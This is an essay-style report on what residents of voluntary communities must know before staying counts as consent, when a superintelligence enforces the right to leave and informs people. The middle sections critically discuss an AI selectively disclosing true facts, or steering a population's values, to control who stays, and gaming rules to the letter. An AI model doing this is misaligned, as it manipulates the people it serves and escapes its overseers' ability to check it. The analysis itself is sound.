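# What people must be told before they can freely stay in or leave a community, when a superintelligence does the telling

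## Why would people's freedom to leave depend on what a superintelligence tells them?

A framework for utopia is a political arrangement in which people live in many different voluntary communities under a single limited authority. The authority stops communities from attacking one another and protects each person's right to leave, but otherwise lets communities run themselves. A monastery and a free-trading port can therefore exist side by side, even if the residents of each would find the other's rules intolerable. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the idea in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and people who think about the long-term future of artificial intelligence have since taken it up. In some of their versions, the authority is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including predicting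 and influencing people.

The right to leave provides most of the moral justification for such a scheme, because members who stay when they could leave have arguably agreed to the rules they live under. But people can only choose places they have heard of, so someone has to tell them what else exists. In this report, the "enforcer" is the authority that protects the right to leave, and the "informant" is whoever tells people about other communities. When the enforcer is a superintelligence, it is also the best-informed informant available.

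Suppose a 19-year-old named Mara grew up in a strict religious community that keeps contact with outsiders to a minimum. As an adult, she has a full right to leave, and nobody will stop her. Everything she knows about life elsewhere comes from her parents, her teachers and whatever the superintelligence has told her.

### What staying is supposed to prove

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can create any world by imagining it, complete with other people, and everyone in it has the same power. Those who prefer a world of their own would leave, and yours would go on without them. A tyrant's world would empty quickly, since his subjects could imagine the same world without him. Some worlds might be stable, though, meaning that nobody in them can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Everyone in a stable world judges it the best one possible,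 and nobody had to settle what a good life is to create it. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it and an "east-berlin" if some people may not (p. 299).

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick thinks people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all, and that even if one did, nobody knows enough to design it. He proposes a filter instead (p. 316). Groups try out ways of living, people leave the ones they dislike, and a community that cannot keep its members has to change or shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick's political philosophy calls this a discovery procedure.

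The freedom to leave also explains why Nozick, a libertarian, accepts communities that are not libertarian. He argues on page 320 that people can contract into limits that a government may not impose on them, so a community may restrict which books circulate or how its members behave sexually. That argument fits Mara less well than it fits someone who joined as an adult. Nozick himself grants on page 324 that "don't join" is a stronger answer to an unhappy member than "leave", since a member already has friends and roots in the place. Mara never joined, so any consent she has given has been by staying.

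The philosopher Ralf Bader shows in *The framework for utopia* that staying in a community is not reliable evidence of approving of it. People may stay because moving would be too great a burden, or because someone coerces them. The community is then stable, but its stability is no evidence that its members think it the best available. Bader concludes that staying counts as such evidence only where there is no coercion and moving imposes no burden.

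Ignorance, like poverty or force, can keep people in a community they would otherwise leave. If Mara has never heard of a farming commune a day's travel away where she would have been happier, her staying at home is no evidence that home is better for her. Ignorance is also harder to detect than poverty or force, because Mara won't complain about missing a place she doesn't know exists, as a woman who knew about it but couldn't afford the journey might.

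### What Nozick left open

On pages 307 and 308, Nozick lists the main ways real life differs from his thought experiment. We cannot create the companions we want, so a community that would suit someone perfectly may never find enough members. Communities get in each other's way, so they need defence and a way to settle disputes. It takes time and money to find out what other communities exist and what they are like, and to move to them. Some communities may also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, to prevent them from freely leaving.

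Learning about other communities can be hard through no one's fault, and better maps or cheaper travel would make it easier. Ending deliberate ignorance, however, means overriding people who want it to continue. Nozick notes that someone must then enforce freedom of movement.

On pages 329 and 330, Nozick describes that someone as a central authority that would prevent invasions, settle conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforce the individual's right to leave. Enforcing even that right gets complicated, for instance when a community has paid for a person's education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills there. Nozick also asks how to select the authority and how to ensure that it does its job and nothing more, but says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on topics such as federations and checks and balances. The Stanford Encyclopedia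 entry finds a similar gap in his earlier account of the minimal state. A monopoly on protection has no competitors, so only political or constitutional limits could restrain it, and Nozick mentions none.

Nozick discusses children in a few sentences on page 330. He writes that someone must somehow ensure that they learn the range of alternatives in the world, but that their home community might think it important that they not find out about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He offers no solution and presents the case as an example of the thinking that still needs to be done.

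For adults, Nozick leans the other way. On page 324, discussing new communities that people may choose to enter, he rules out compulsory information programmes and waiting periods as paternalistic. Together, his two passages imply that no one still owes Mara, at 19, a lesson about the outside world, so the use she can make of her freedom depends heavily on whether she got one as a child.

### One class from one government

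Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes some of the missing institutions. A wizard reveals an uninhabited chain of islands, and groups of like-minded people found colonies there, usually with their own charters. A central government called UniGov keeps an army to crush anyone who invades a neighbour and stops communities from polluting one another. It also bans what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside information, and nobody may force more on it.

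Alexander gives the example of a daughter of conservative Christian settlers who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. UniGov will fly her out for free once she reaches its embassy, and it will destroy any community that tries to coerce her into staying. But she may be too young to know that she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. So UniGov requires every child to take a class from one of its representatives. The children learn about the other communities, get a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and are told where to find the nearest official who can take a request to leave.

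Alexander treats the class as one of the few exceptions to UniGov's otherwise minimal role, and he admits that it is not a perfect solution. The class gives UniGov more power than it seems to, because UniGov keeps all other uninvited outsiders away from a closed community. For a girl like Mara, the government's teacher may be the only outsider who ever describes the world beyond her community. If so, her freedom to leave depends heavily on who writes the syllabus and on what counts as non-brainwashed.

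Human teachers can do only limited damage. A teacher gives roughly the same lesson to a whole class and has little idea which pupils will eventually leave the community, and some pupils will not believe any of the lesson.

### Replacing the government with a superintelligence

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, writes that Nozick's scheme is arguably the nearest thing to a consensus about a good society after advanced AI among AI alignment researchers, effective altruists and neighbouring groups. That judgement is based on a reading of what these small groups have published, not on a survey. The scheme is attractive because, in a world of many communities, nobody has to pick a single perfect society. William MacAskill, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), urges humility about utopias because past generations were so often confident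 and wrong about them.

The proposals differ in how much they leave to machines. Ramsahoye suggests a version of UniGov in which AI agents represent the various cultures and negotiate for them. Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, goes further, imagining a separate utopia for each person, with an AI advocate acting for that person under baseline rules such as a ban on unwanted torture. In the discussion that followed, Roko added a "cosmic block", which a utopia could use to hide its existence from some or all of the others. Roko also called informed consent the neatest boundary between acceptable and unacceptable treatment inside a utopia. But nobody can give informed consent to staying in a utopia if cosmic blocks hide all the places they would have preferred.

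Children are a hard case here too. Tamsin Leake's story *everything is okay* is set in a utopia under the care of a superintelligence named Elua. When a reader asked about descendants, Leake replied that the rules in a related piece allow only copies of existing people because children were too hard to figure out, though Elua might be able to.

Anyone who cares about the right to leave should want a superintelligent informant, because it would remove much of what worried Nozick on page 307. It could describe every community to Mara in her own dialect, answer her questions at any hour, arrange the journey, and overrule the elders if they wanted to keep her ignorant. Finding out about other communities would take her almost no effort, which would bring her much closer to the conditions under which, by Bader's reasoning, staying means something.

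The same system would know every community, predict how each listener will react, and control whether people can leave. Mara could hardly check what it told her about a farming commune if her own community had closed off other sources. Depending on which of the thousands of true things about the commune it told her, she would leave tonight or stay home for life. A human teacher mostly can't tell which facts would lead to which choice, but a superintelligence that predicts people well enough would know her decision before it chose what to tell her.

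In Nozick's thought experiment, people who imagine worlds may not fill them with inhabitants guaranteed to want to stay. On pages 303 and 304 he extends the ban to indirect methods, such as giving someone a past that will make them want to stay. But he limits it to effects that the world's creator knows about: "If he doesn't know about it, he can't exploit it." That exemption would cover most of what human parents and teachers do to the people they raise, but very little of what a superintelligence does. Ramsahoye describes a hypothetical case in which AI gradually steers what a population thinks and values while people experience the process as voluntary. The AI could do this without lying to people or preventing them from leaving.

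If the enforcer opened every channel and let everyone talk to Mara, it would help her find the commune, but it might also destroy the community she would be choosing to stay in. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, explains that the barriers that protect a small culture from being swamped by a larger one also trap its members and shut out what they might learn from others. He thinks this problem can be solved only if the barriers can be selective, and he regards whether they can be as an open question. Someone would also have to decide what selective barriers let through, and under these proposals that could well be the enforcer.

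Strict rules for the enforcer may not be enough either. Thomas Cederborg, commenting on Roko's proposal, doubts that rules written by humans can protect anyone from a cleverer AI with its own plans for that person. In his example, an AI acts for Bob, whose morality demands the punishment of heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The rules forbid torture and require every newly created mind to welcome its own creation. So the AI creates an altered Steve who is glad to exist but suffers horribly from purely internal causes, which horrifies the real Steve. When Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules need only be strong enough, Cederborg replied that his example already assumed perfect enforcement. Although that case is far-fetched, a milder one is plausible. An enforcer that prefers fewer departures, perhaps because departures cause disputes, could follow a rule against lying and blocking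 exits to the letter and still get Mara to stay.

Nozick could leave the control of the authority he describes to the literature on checks and balances because that literature deals with humans overseeing other humans. A judge can follow a minister's reasoning well enough to overrule it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines what happens when overseers can no longer follow the reasoning they are supposed to check. The paper applies its framework to six existing arrangements, then turns to a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses any human institution and holds a defined role in government. It argues that failures of governance persist even on favourable assumptions about alignment, meaning how reliably the system pursues the goals it should.

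Leake is more hopeful, arguing in the comments on *everything is okay* that a correctly aligned superintelligence could surely be trusted with such power, and would at least know how it might fail and tell us. The reader Leake was debating distrusted centralized power by default and, without an Elua as good as the one in the story, wanted a few close friends to hold the power to intervene. Leake has a point, since a system that sincerely wants Mara to choose well is a better guardian than a human government with a grudge against her church. But having the system disclose its own failings is a circular safeguard, because Mara would have to trust the system to report them. Good will also doesn't settle what the system should tell her. Her mother, a former member and a visiting anthropologist could each describe her community honestly and still give different accounts. The superintelligence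 has to choose among these accounts, combine them or say nothing, and it can foresee where she will live afterwards in each case.

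## How much must members know before staying counts as consent?

What a superintelligence should tell Mara depends partly on how much she must know for her staying to count as consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume attacked the theory that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. A poor peasant, he wrote, "knows no foreign language or manners" and lives from day to day on small wages, so it makes little sense to say that he freely chooses to stay. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the ocean.

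In a rich enough world, someone could pay the peasant's fare and translate for him, but Hume's less famous argument, one paragraph earlier in his essay, is harder to deal with. He says people can consent silently only if they believe they have a choice. Most people think they owe allegiance to a government because of where they were born, and it would be absurd to infer consent from the behaviour of someone who denies having chosen anything. His best case of silent consent is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler, government and laws. Mara knows her community's laws at least as well as any settler would, but unlike the settler, she doesn't know anywhere else to live.

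The possible answers to how much of that knowledge she needs run from nothing to everything.

| Standard | What Mara has to know before her staying counts as consent |
|---|---|
| Open door | Nothing, as long as nobody would stop her from leaving |
| Known exit | That other communities exist, that she may join them, and how to go |
| Material facts | Also the facts that a reasonable person, or Mara in particular, would consider important in choosing |
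| Comparison | The main alternatives, well enough to weigh them against home |
| Full information | Everything relevant, including what each life is like from the inside |

The middle of this range is the most defensible. Others owe Mara the material facts, but her staying can count as consent even if she understands only how to leave and what membership commits her to. The freedom to leave is not enough by itself for consent, though it may be a reasonable test for when outsiders should not interfere. Comparison with the alternatives and full information are worth offering as far as possible, but if consent required them, hardly anyone's would be valid.

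### An unlocked door

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is the best-known defender of relying on members' freedom to leave. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), he argued that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal groups because individuals are free to associate with whom they like and to leave. Marlies Galenkamp, in a paper on the limits of tolerance for minority groups, quotes his remark that if a woman goes on living in a community that outsiders think treats her unjustly, even though she is free to leave, "our concern about the injustice diminishes". Kukathas attached two conditions: the wider society must be open to people who want to leave their groups, and no group may treat its members in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways.

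In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) argues that people can be free in a community without knowing that they could leave it. His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted that role and doesn't want to live anywhere else. Kukathas considers her free because she may leave and has not rejected her life, and he thinks she need not make any choice to remain free. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat 2021) examines her case in detail. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan 2006) connects this view with Kukathas's general account of freedom, in which people are free if they may act on their preferences, whatever those preferences are and however they came to have them.

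Kukathas has good reasons for asking so little, one of which is that an unexamined life can be a good life. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) describes his example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows little of the world beyond his locality and so has little ability to evaluate his beliefs. The fisherman is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. He may even have an interest in avoiding challenges to his view of the world. It would insult him, and do him no good, to say that he hasn't consented to stay until he has studied the alternatives.

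Kukathas (2001), who also worries about power, imagines two societies that both begin with a ban on aggression. In the first, the Federation of Liberty, outsiders leave every community alone, even one that keeps its members ignorant of any possibility of leaving. Sympathisers may broadcast news of the outside world, but they cannot insist that a community stop blocking the signal or let its members listen. They may rescue someone who appoints them as her agents, but they may not force their way in to find out whether anyone wants to be rescued.

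In the other society, the Union of Liberty, every community needs its members' consent. A central judicial body therefore has to decide what consent means and who may intervene where it is missing. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to take control of that body. He admits that either society might contain little liberty, but he prefers the Federation because it does not set up a final authority from which nobody can dissent.

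A framework for utopia already has a central authority, which weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. The more members must know, the more closely that authority has to inspect communities to make sure they know it. It can check from outside whether a door is unlocked, but it would have to examine Mara herself to check whether she understands her alternatives.

In a 1992 reply to Kukathas's article, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that Kukathas would consider a woman substantially free to leave even if her community had denied her literacy, education and any chance to learn about the outside world. *The Inviolable Conscience*, the Mises Institute's review of Kukathas's book, describes a related worry of Kymlicka's. If women accept a narrow set of options only because they were taught certain doctrines from their earliest years and never met an alternative, their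 choices may not really be their own.

Baccarini and Perhat make the objection harder to answer by inventing a second woman, Meliha. Fatima is content, so her ignorance seems harmless. Meliha is miserable in her closed community and finds its treatment of women outrageous, but she doesn't know that people live differently elsewhere. Nobody forces her to stay, so she is free by Kukathas's test. Yet she lives against her conscience, and his theory is meant to protect conscience. An enforcer that looked only at who stays and who leaves could not tell the two women apart.

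Kukathas seemed less sure in 2001. In an essay that year, he wrote that people in the Federation might not enjoy liberty because, among other reasons, they grew up without knowing it was desirable. He could still defend the open door if he gave up any claim to consent and argued that outsiders should leave a community alone as long as its members acquiesce, whether or not they have agreed to anything. That position on when to interfere is coherent, but it doesn't much help defenders of a framework for utopia, who want to say that Mara lives under strict rules because she accepted them.

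### Knowing that there is somewhere to go

Telling Meliha that other communities exist and how to reach one would solve her first problem. She would then also meet Hume's requirement, because she would know that staying was up to her. UniGov's compulsory class in Scott Alexander's archipelago is meant to teach roughly this much.

Baccarini and Perhat then imagine that Meliha has this knowledge and wants to leave. Without help, she would probably die on the journey, and if she arrived, she would have none of the skills she needed to live decently among strangers. They conclude that people need the capability to leave as well as information about where to go.

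The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a similar argument about real communities. She thought the right to leave was indispensable and must override any right of the group (quoted in Ben-Porath 2010, *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*). But in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that girls in many groups are much less able than boys to use that right. Girls often get less schooling, marry young, and learn from childhood that their role is to serve and obey. The members with the strongest reasons to leave may therefore be the least able to. They also have less influence within the group, because leaders pay more attention to people who might leave.

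Fagan describes Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abuse them. These women have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but a woman who uses it is likely to lose her community and, with it, much of her sense of who she is. She may already know that other Dutch women divorce and remarry. More facts about divorce would do little for her, because she is held back by how leaving would change who she is.

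The American political theorist William Galston is friendlier to traditional communities than Okin, but in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he still gives four conditions for a meaningful right to exit. People must have chances to learn about other ways of life (the knowledge condition) and be able to assess them if they come to want to (the capacity condition). They must not be subject to brainwashing or other non-physical coercion (the psychological condition). Those who want to leave must be able to take part effectively in at least one other way of life (the fitness condition).

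Mara might meet the first two of Galston's conditions and fail the others. She has heard of the farming commune, and years of arguing about scripture have made her good at assessing claims. But she has also learned that people who leave are damned, which her teachers sincerely believe, and it is hard to say whether that is brainwashing or just a religious education. She has never had a job or rented a room. A superintelligence could teach her to do both in a few weeks, so fitness may be the easiest condition to meet. The psychological condition will be much harder, because an informant that tried to undo her teachers' lessons would be trying to change her beliefs.

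Ben-Porath thinks governments should concentrate on what happens to people after they leave a community. Her example is the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some of these young men left voluntarily, and the leader expelled others. Many then struggled with unemployment, drug abuse and isolation, and she notes that their experiences may have discouraged other boys from leaving. She proposes "entrance paths", policies that help adults who have left find work and take part in social and civic life. An advantage of this approach is that it demands little from the community.

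Past some point, such help changes the community people are leaving. In a 2005 article about the Amish, whose teenagers may try outside life before they commit to the church, Steven Mazie argues that liberals who emphasise tolerance greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires. He also argues that liberals who emphasise autonomy fail to see how much intervention it would take to provide one.

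Even with every entrance path in place, Mara needs to know more than how to leave. Suppose she stays because she believes that her parents could never speak to her again if she left. The church changed that rule ten years ago, but the elders have not mentioned it. She knows that she may leave and where to go, but she is staying because of a mistake that one sentence would have corrected.

### What a doctor would owe her

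Medical law often deals with this sort of mistake, because patients regularly agree to treatment they know little about. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, had an operation for back pain. The surgeon, William Spence, had not told him about the risk of paralysis, which Spence later put at about one per cent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the operation and became paralysed. Spence said that mentioning the risk might deter patients from surgery they needed.

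In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American federal appeals court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors could not rely on their profession's customs to settle what to disclose.

The UK Supreme Court added to this test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 or 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because she thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and whatever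 they know, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. They must also describe reasonable alternative treatments, and they cannot meet the duty by bombarding the patient with technical detail.

In both cases the doctor kept quiet because of what the patient might decide. An enforcer that didn't tell Mara about the commune's attractions, to spare her a painful break with her family, would be withholding information for the same reason, though its predictions would be much better than a doctor's.

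For Mara, the material facts would probably include what she would lose by leaving, whether she could come back, what the commune demands of newcomers, and how people from communities like hers have fared there. The rule about the particular patient would also require far more of a superintelligence than of an obstetrician with a ten-minute appointment. If the superintelligence can foresee nearly everything Mara would care about, it owes her facts she would never have thought to ask for.

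The comparison with medicine has weak points. A surgeon proposes one operation on one day, and there are usually only a few alternatives. Nobody proposes staying to Mara, so there is no obvious time to inform her, and there may be thousands of places she could go. An informant would have to decide when to inform her, perhaps when she comes of age and again whenever she asks, and which communities are reasonable alternatives for her. Both decisions could affect where she ends up.

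Medicine also suggests an answer to the case of Kukathas's fisherman. Patients may decline to hear the details of an operation and still consent to it. The fisherman could likewise decline a description of the wider world. He would need to know that there was a description to decline, which is more than Kukathas requires, but he would not have to study or doubt anything.

People can be told facts without understanding them. Studies of clinical trials have repeatedly found that many participants misunderstand basic points, such as the risks or the fact that a treatment is experimental. If valid consent required understanding everything that researchers must disclose, many of these people would not have validly consented to the trials they joined.

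Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich reject that conclusion in "Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?" (2021). They argue that disclosure and understanding are required for different reasons. Researchers who hold back relevant facts gain illegitimate control over the participant's decision, much as they would by lying. Understanding is required because people cannot agree to something unless they know that they are being asked, that they may refuse, and what they would be agreeing to. A participant can therefore give valid consent without understanding everything the researchers were required to tell her.

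By this reasoning, Mara must understand that she may leave, how she would do it, and which rules she accepts by staying. Others must make the remaining material facts available to her, but her staying can count as consent even if she only skims them. Whether her consent is valid also depends on why she doesn't know something. If the elders hide the new rule about visits, they control her choice and make her consent invalid. But if she doesn't know about the commune because it is so new that nobody around her has heard of it, nobody has controlled her choice, and her consent can still be valid.

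This is compatible with Ralf Bader's point about staying as evidence of approval, even though any ignorance weakens that evidence, whoever is to blame for it, because consent has two uses here. Mara's consent gives the elders permission to hold her to the rules, and honest disclosure and a basic grasp of her position are enough for that. Her staying can also be evidence that home suits her, and that evidence gets better with everything relevant that she learns.

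A superintelligent informant would know about every community, so ignorance would rarely be blameless. If Mara had never heard of a community, either she had declined to listen or someone had decided not to tell her. The informant could also tell her everything and still keep her from understanding it, by predicting which sentences she would skim and putting the awkward facts there. The ban on burying patients in detail would therefore have to apply to it strictly. Disclosure should count only if Mara could find and follow the important facts with ordinary effort.

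### Lives that nobody can describe in advance

Members may be unable to compare the alternatives properly, however good the informant is. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. It can teach her something she could not have learned without it, such as the taste of a durian, and it can change what she cares about. Having a child usually does both, and moving from a strict religious community to a commune whose members share property and raise children together might too. In Paul's most famous example, you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it, but they can't explain what it is like, and they are judging it by what they care about as vampires.

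According to the standard theory of rational choice, Mara should work out the expected value of each option. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its value to Mara. Paul argues that if Mara wants to choose based on what each life would be like for her, she can't assign a *u* to a life unlike any she has known. And if moving would change her values, it is unclear whether she should use the values she has now or those she would have afterwards.

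Several philosophers have replied that people can estimate the value of a life they can't imagine. Richard Pettigrew treats a person's future values as one more thing for her to be uncertain about. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that testimony and other ordinary evidence can support an estimate. Suppose Mara rates life at home at 50 out of 100. Of the people like her who joined the commune, 70 per cent rate their lives there at 80 and the other 30 per cent at 10. The expected value of moving is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10, or 59, so the evidence favours going even though she can't picture the place.

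This is a good reply to the problem of unknown experiences, but it doesn't settle whose values should count. The ratings come from people the commune has changed. By Mara's present values, the lives of its happy members may deserve only 30, because they have stopped praying and don't miss it. The sum is then 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10, or 24, and she should stay at home. So whether she should leave home depends on whether she judges by her present values or by those she would acquire in the commune. Paul suggests that people in this position ask themselves whether they want to find out who they would become.

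A trial stay would teach Mara some of what descriptions leave out. After a month at the commune, she would know how long the meetings last and whether she missed the hymns. But a month is too short to learn what it is like to grow old there, and a visitor with a return ticket doesn't live quite as the members do.

More seriously, the stay could change her before she makes her choice. Suppose Mara spends a year at the commune, loses her faith, and decides to move there for good. Her elders would say the commune converted her, while her new friends would say she could finally see clearly. Both descriptions fit. Banning trial stays wouldn't solve this, since 19 years at home have done more to form her values than one year away could.

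Mara can still compare lives roughly, using statistics, visits and the accounts of people who have lived in both places, but nobody can give her a comparison from a standpoint that no community has shaped. An informant should help her compare if she wants to. But if consent required comparing lives, the fisherman and most people who have ever lived would not count as having consented.

### Knowing everything

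Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want if she were fully informed. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for Mara is what an idealised adviser would want her to want. The adviser is Mara herself with complete knowledge of her own nature and circumstances. A superintelligence might seem able to bring the ordinary Mara close to the adviser's position by telling her everything.

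David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that anyone could be a fully informed adviser. Reports would not be enough, for reasons much like Paul's, so the adviser would have to experience the different lives herself. If she lived them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives would alter the later ones. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Someone who remembers the alternatives can't find out what that life is like from the inside. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recall all of them at the end, but each life would have come with its own way of judging lives, and these might not produce a single verdict.

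This objection applies directly to Mara. Part of what her community offers may be a life in which people don't spend their time thinking about where else they could be. The superintelligence would take that life away from her by giving her full information about every community.

Connie Rosati objects in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that anyone able to take in so many lives would need a mind and personality very unlike Mara's, and it is not obvious why Mara should care what such a person would want for her. Sobel considers the possibility that the fully informed Mara would see the ordinary Mara's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and think the ordinary Mara would be better off dead.

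A more intelligent informant would not remove these obstacles, because they come from limits on what one person can know and still be the same person. A superintelligence could try to avoid them by predicting what a fully informed Mara would choose and treating the prediction as her answer. But then it would no longer matter whether she actually stayed or left, and the enforcer could announce the consent of people who had never been asked. Even someone who thinks that what is good for people is what they would choose if fully informed should reject this as a test of whether they have consented.

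### When a few well-informed movers are enough

Economists have usually asked whether a system of many communities works well overall, a separate question from whether each resident has consented. In "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout described households that choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods. By moving to the town that suits them, they reveal which public services they want and are willing to pay for. His model assumes that they know all the differences between towns in taxes and spending. It also assumes that there are many towns, that moving is free, and that nobody's job restricts where they live.

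Later surveys found that residents often know very little about local taxes and services, which seemed to undermine the theory. Paul Teske and colleagues defended it in the *American Political Science Review* in 1993, using a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of informed people may be enough. Most supermarket customers don't compare prices with other stores, but they all benefit if the manager fears losing those who do. In the survey, well-off people who had recently moved tended to be among the better informed, and local governments have good reason to compete for them. David Lowery and colleagues disputed this reading of the evidence in the same journal two years later.

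If Teske and colleagues are right, the filter in Nozick's framework could work even if most people know very little. Suppose a tenth of a community's members follow what goes on elsewhere and would leave if the elders became cruel. The elders then have a reason to treat everybody decently. But this protects the uninformed only if they want roughly the same things as the informed, and if the elders can't keep the informed happy with private favours. In a community of the kind Okin described, where only the men travel, their knowledge might secure good treatment only for men.

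A threat to leave works only if the elders mind losing people, and sometimes they don't. Ben-Porath explains that the leader of the Fundamentalist sect sent young men away because polygamy required fewer young men than women. A related danger, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, so a failing organisation loses the people most likely to demand improvements.

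Informed movers put little pressure on Mara's community. Nearly all its new members are children of existing members, so few outsiders compare it with other places before joining, and the elders may be relieved when a doubter leaves. Competition is therefore weakest in the kind of community where members know least. Even if it worked well there, other people's knowledge could not turn Mara's staying into consent, just as one patient's knowledge of the risks doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on another.

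## May a community keep its members from learning about other ways of life?

Mara was five, too young to agree, when her parents and teachers decided what she would hear about the outside world. At 19 she is ignorant of the farming commune, and their decision has shaped her beliefs, her skills and the questions she thinks of asking. Some adults choose ignorance for themselves, as a monk does when he joins an enclosed order, and a community may do a great deal to honour that choice. It has less authority over what its children learn, though more than many liberals would give it.

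### A child's claim to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the best-known case for the child in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Adults have rights that young children can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Feinberg argued that these rights are held in trust for children until they grow up, and that other people can violate them before then. A baby can't yet use the right to walk down the street, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate it. Similarly, Mara could not have used the right to leave her community at six, but the adults who raised her could already have made it useless to her.

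But nobody can keep every option open. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin won't become a champion swimmer, and some lives are open only to people who grew up in them. If Mara's parents had taught her to compare religions, she could still have joined their church at 30, but not with the faith of someone who had never thought of it as one choice among several. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that children have no distinct right to such a future. He thinks that any justified claims made in the name of that right follow from the child's interests or from other uncontroversial rights. If he is right, closing off an option does not by itself wrong a child. Mara would have to point to an interest that her ignorance damaged, such as her interest in finding a life she can bear.

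Closed communities can build on this point, because every upbringing closes off some ways of life. Secular parents in a city don't send their daughter to live among the Amish for a year so she can compare, and few children of such parents become Amish. Devout parents want to share with their children what they consider most important, and a faith built on unquestioned habits takes a whole childhood to form. If the enforcer trained every child to compare ways of life, the framework might contain thousands of communities that differed in dress and diet but all treated belief as a matter of personal choice. It would then offer less variety than Nozick hoped for.

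These arguments support a parent's right to teach a way of life with complete conviction, but they give much less support to hiding other ways of life. A girl can grow up believing her church is right while knowing that most of the world disagrees. Concealment also does far more harm to children who turn out to be unable to live the life their parents prepared them for, like the lesbian daughter in Scott Alexander's archipelago, and nobody can identify these children at age five. The community loses something real when they leave, but they never agreed to sustain it.

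### What a government may teach when parents object

American courts have dealt with this conflict mostly in disputes about schools. Their rulings limit governments rather than communities, so they are mainly relevant to what an enforcer may teach a child whose parents object.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law requiring children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send their children after the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. They feared "worldly" influence, and high school would have taken the teenagers away from home during the years when they learn the work of an Amish adult. The court ruled that the state could not force the children to attend.

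Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the other justices had considered only what the parents wanted. One daughter, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school, so Douglas accepted the result for her father but not for the other two fathers. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents' (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). Justice Byron White pointed out that many Amish children left the faith as adults and then had to make their way in the larger world.

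Stewart's reply is weak, since the record lacked the other children's views only because nobody had asked them. But asking has limits too, because a 14-year-old who has known only one life can hardly say how she would like another. Frieda Yoder also testified in a case in which her father was a defendant. Questioning the other children would have identified any who already wanted to go to high school, but not those who would have wanted to if they had known more about it.

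Fifteen years later, in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, a federal appeals court considered whether parents could object to particular lessons. Seven fundamentalist Christian families in Tennessee had sued over a series of reading books that, Education Week (1987) reported, they thought promoted feminism, religious tolerance and situational ethics. The trial judge ruled that mere exposure to the books violated the children's religious freedom. The appeals court reversed because, according to Church Law & Tax's *Free Exercise Clause Not Violated by Textbooks Used in Public Schools*, nobody had to affirm or deny a religious belief or do anything their religion forbade. Judge Kennedy wrote in a concurrence that even if the books burdened the families' religion, the state's interest in teaching pupils to think critically and make their own judgements would justify the burden.

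The U.S. Supreme Court gave parents much more in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school board had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English classes, then stopped letting parents withdraw their children from those lessons. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. The court ruled six to three that, while the case continued, the board had to tell them in advance when the books would be used and excuse their children.

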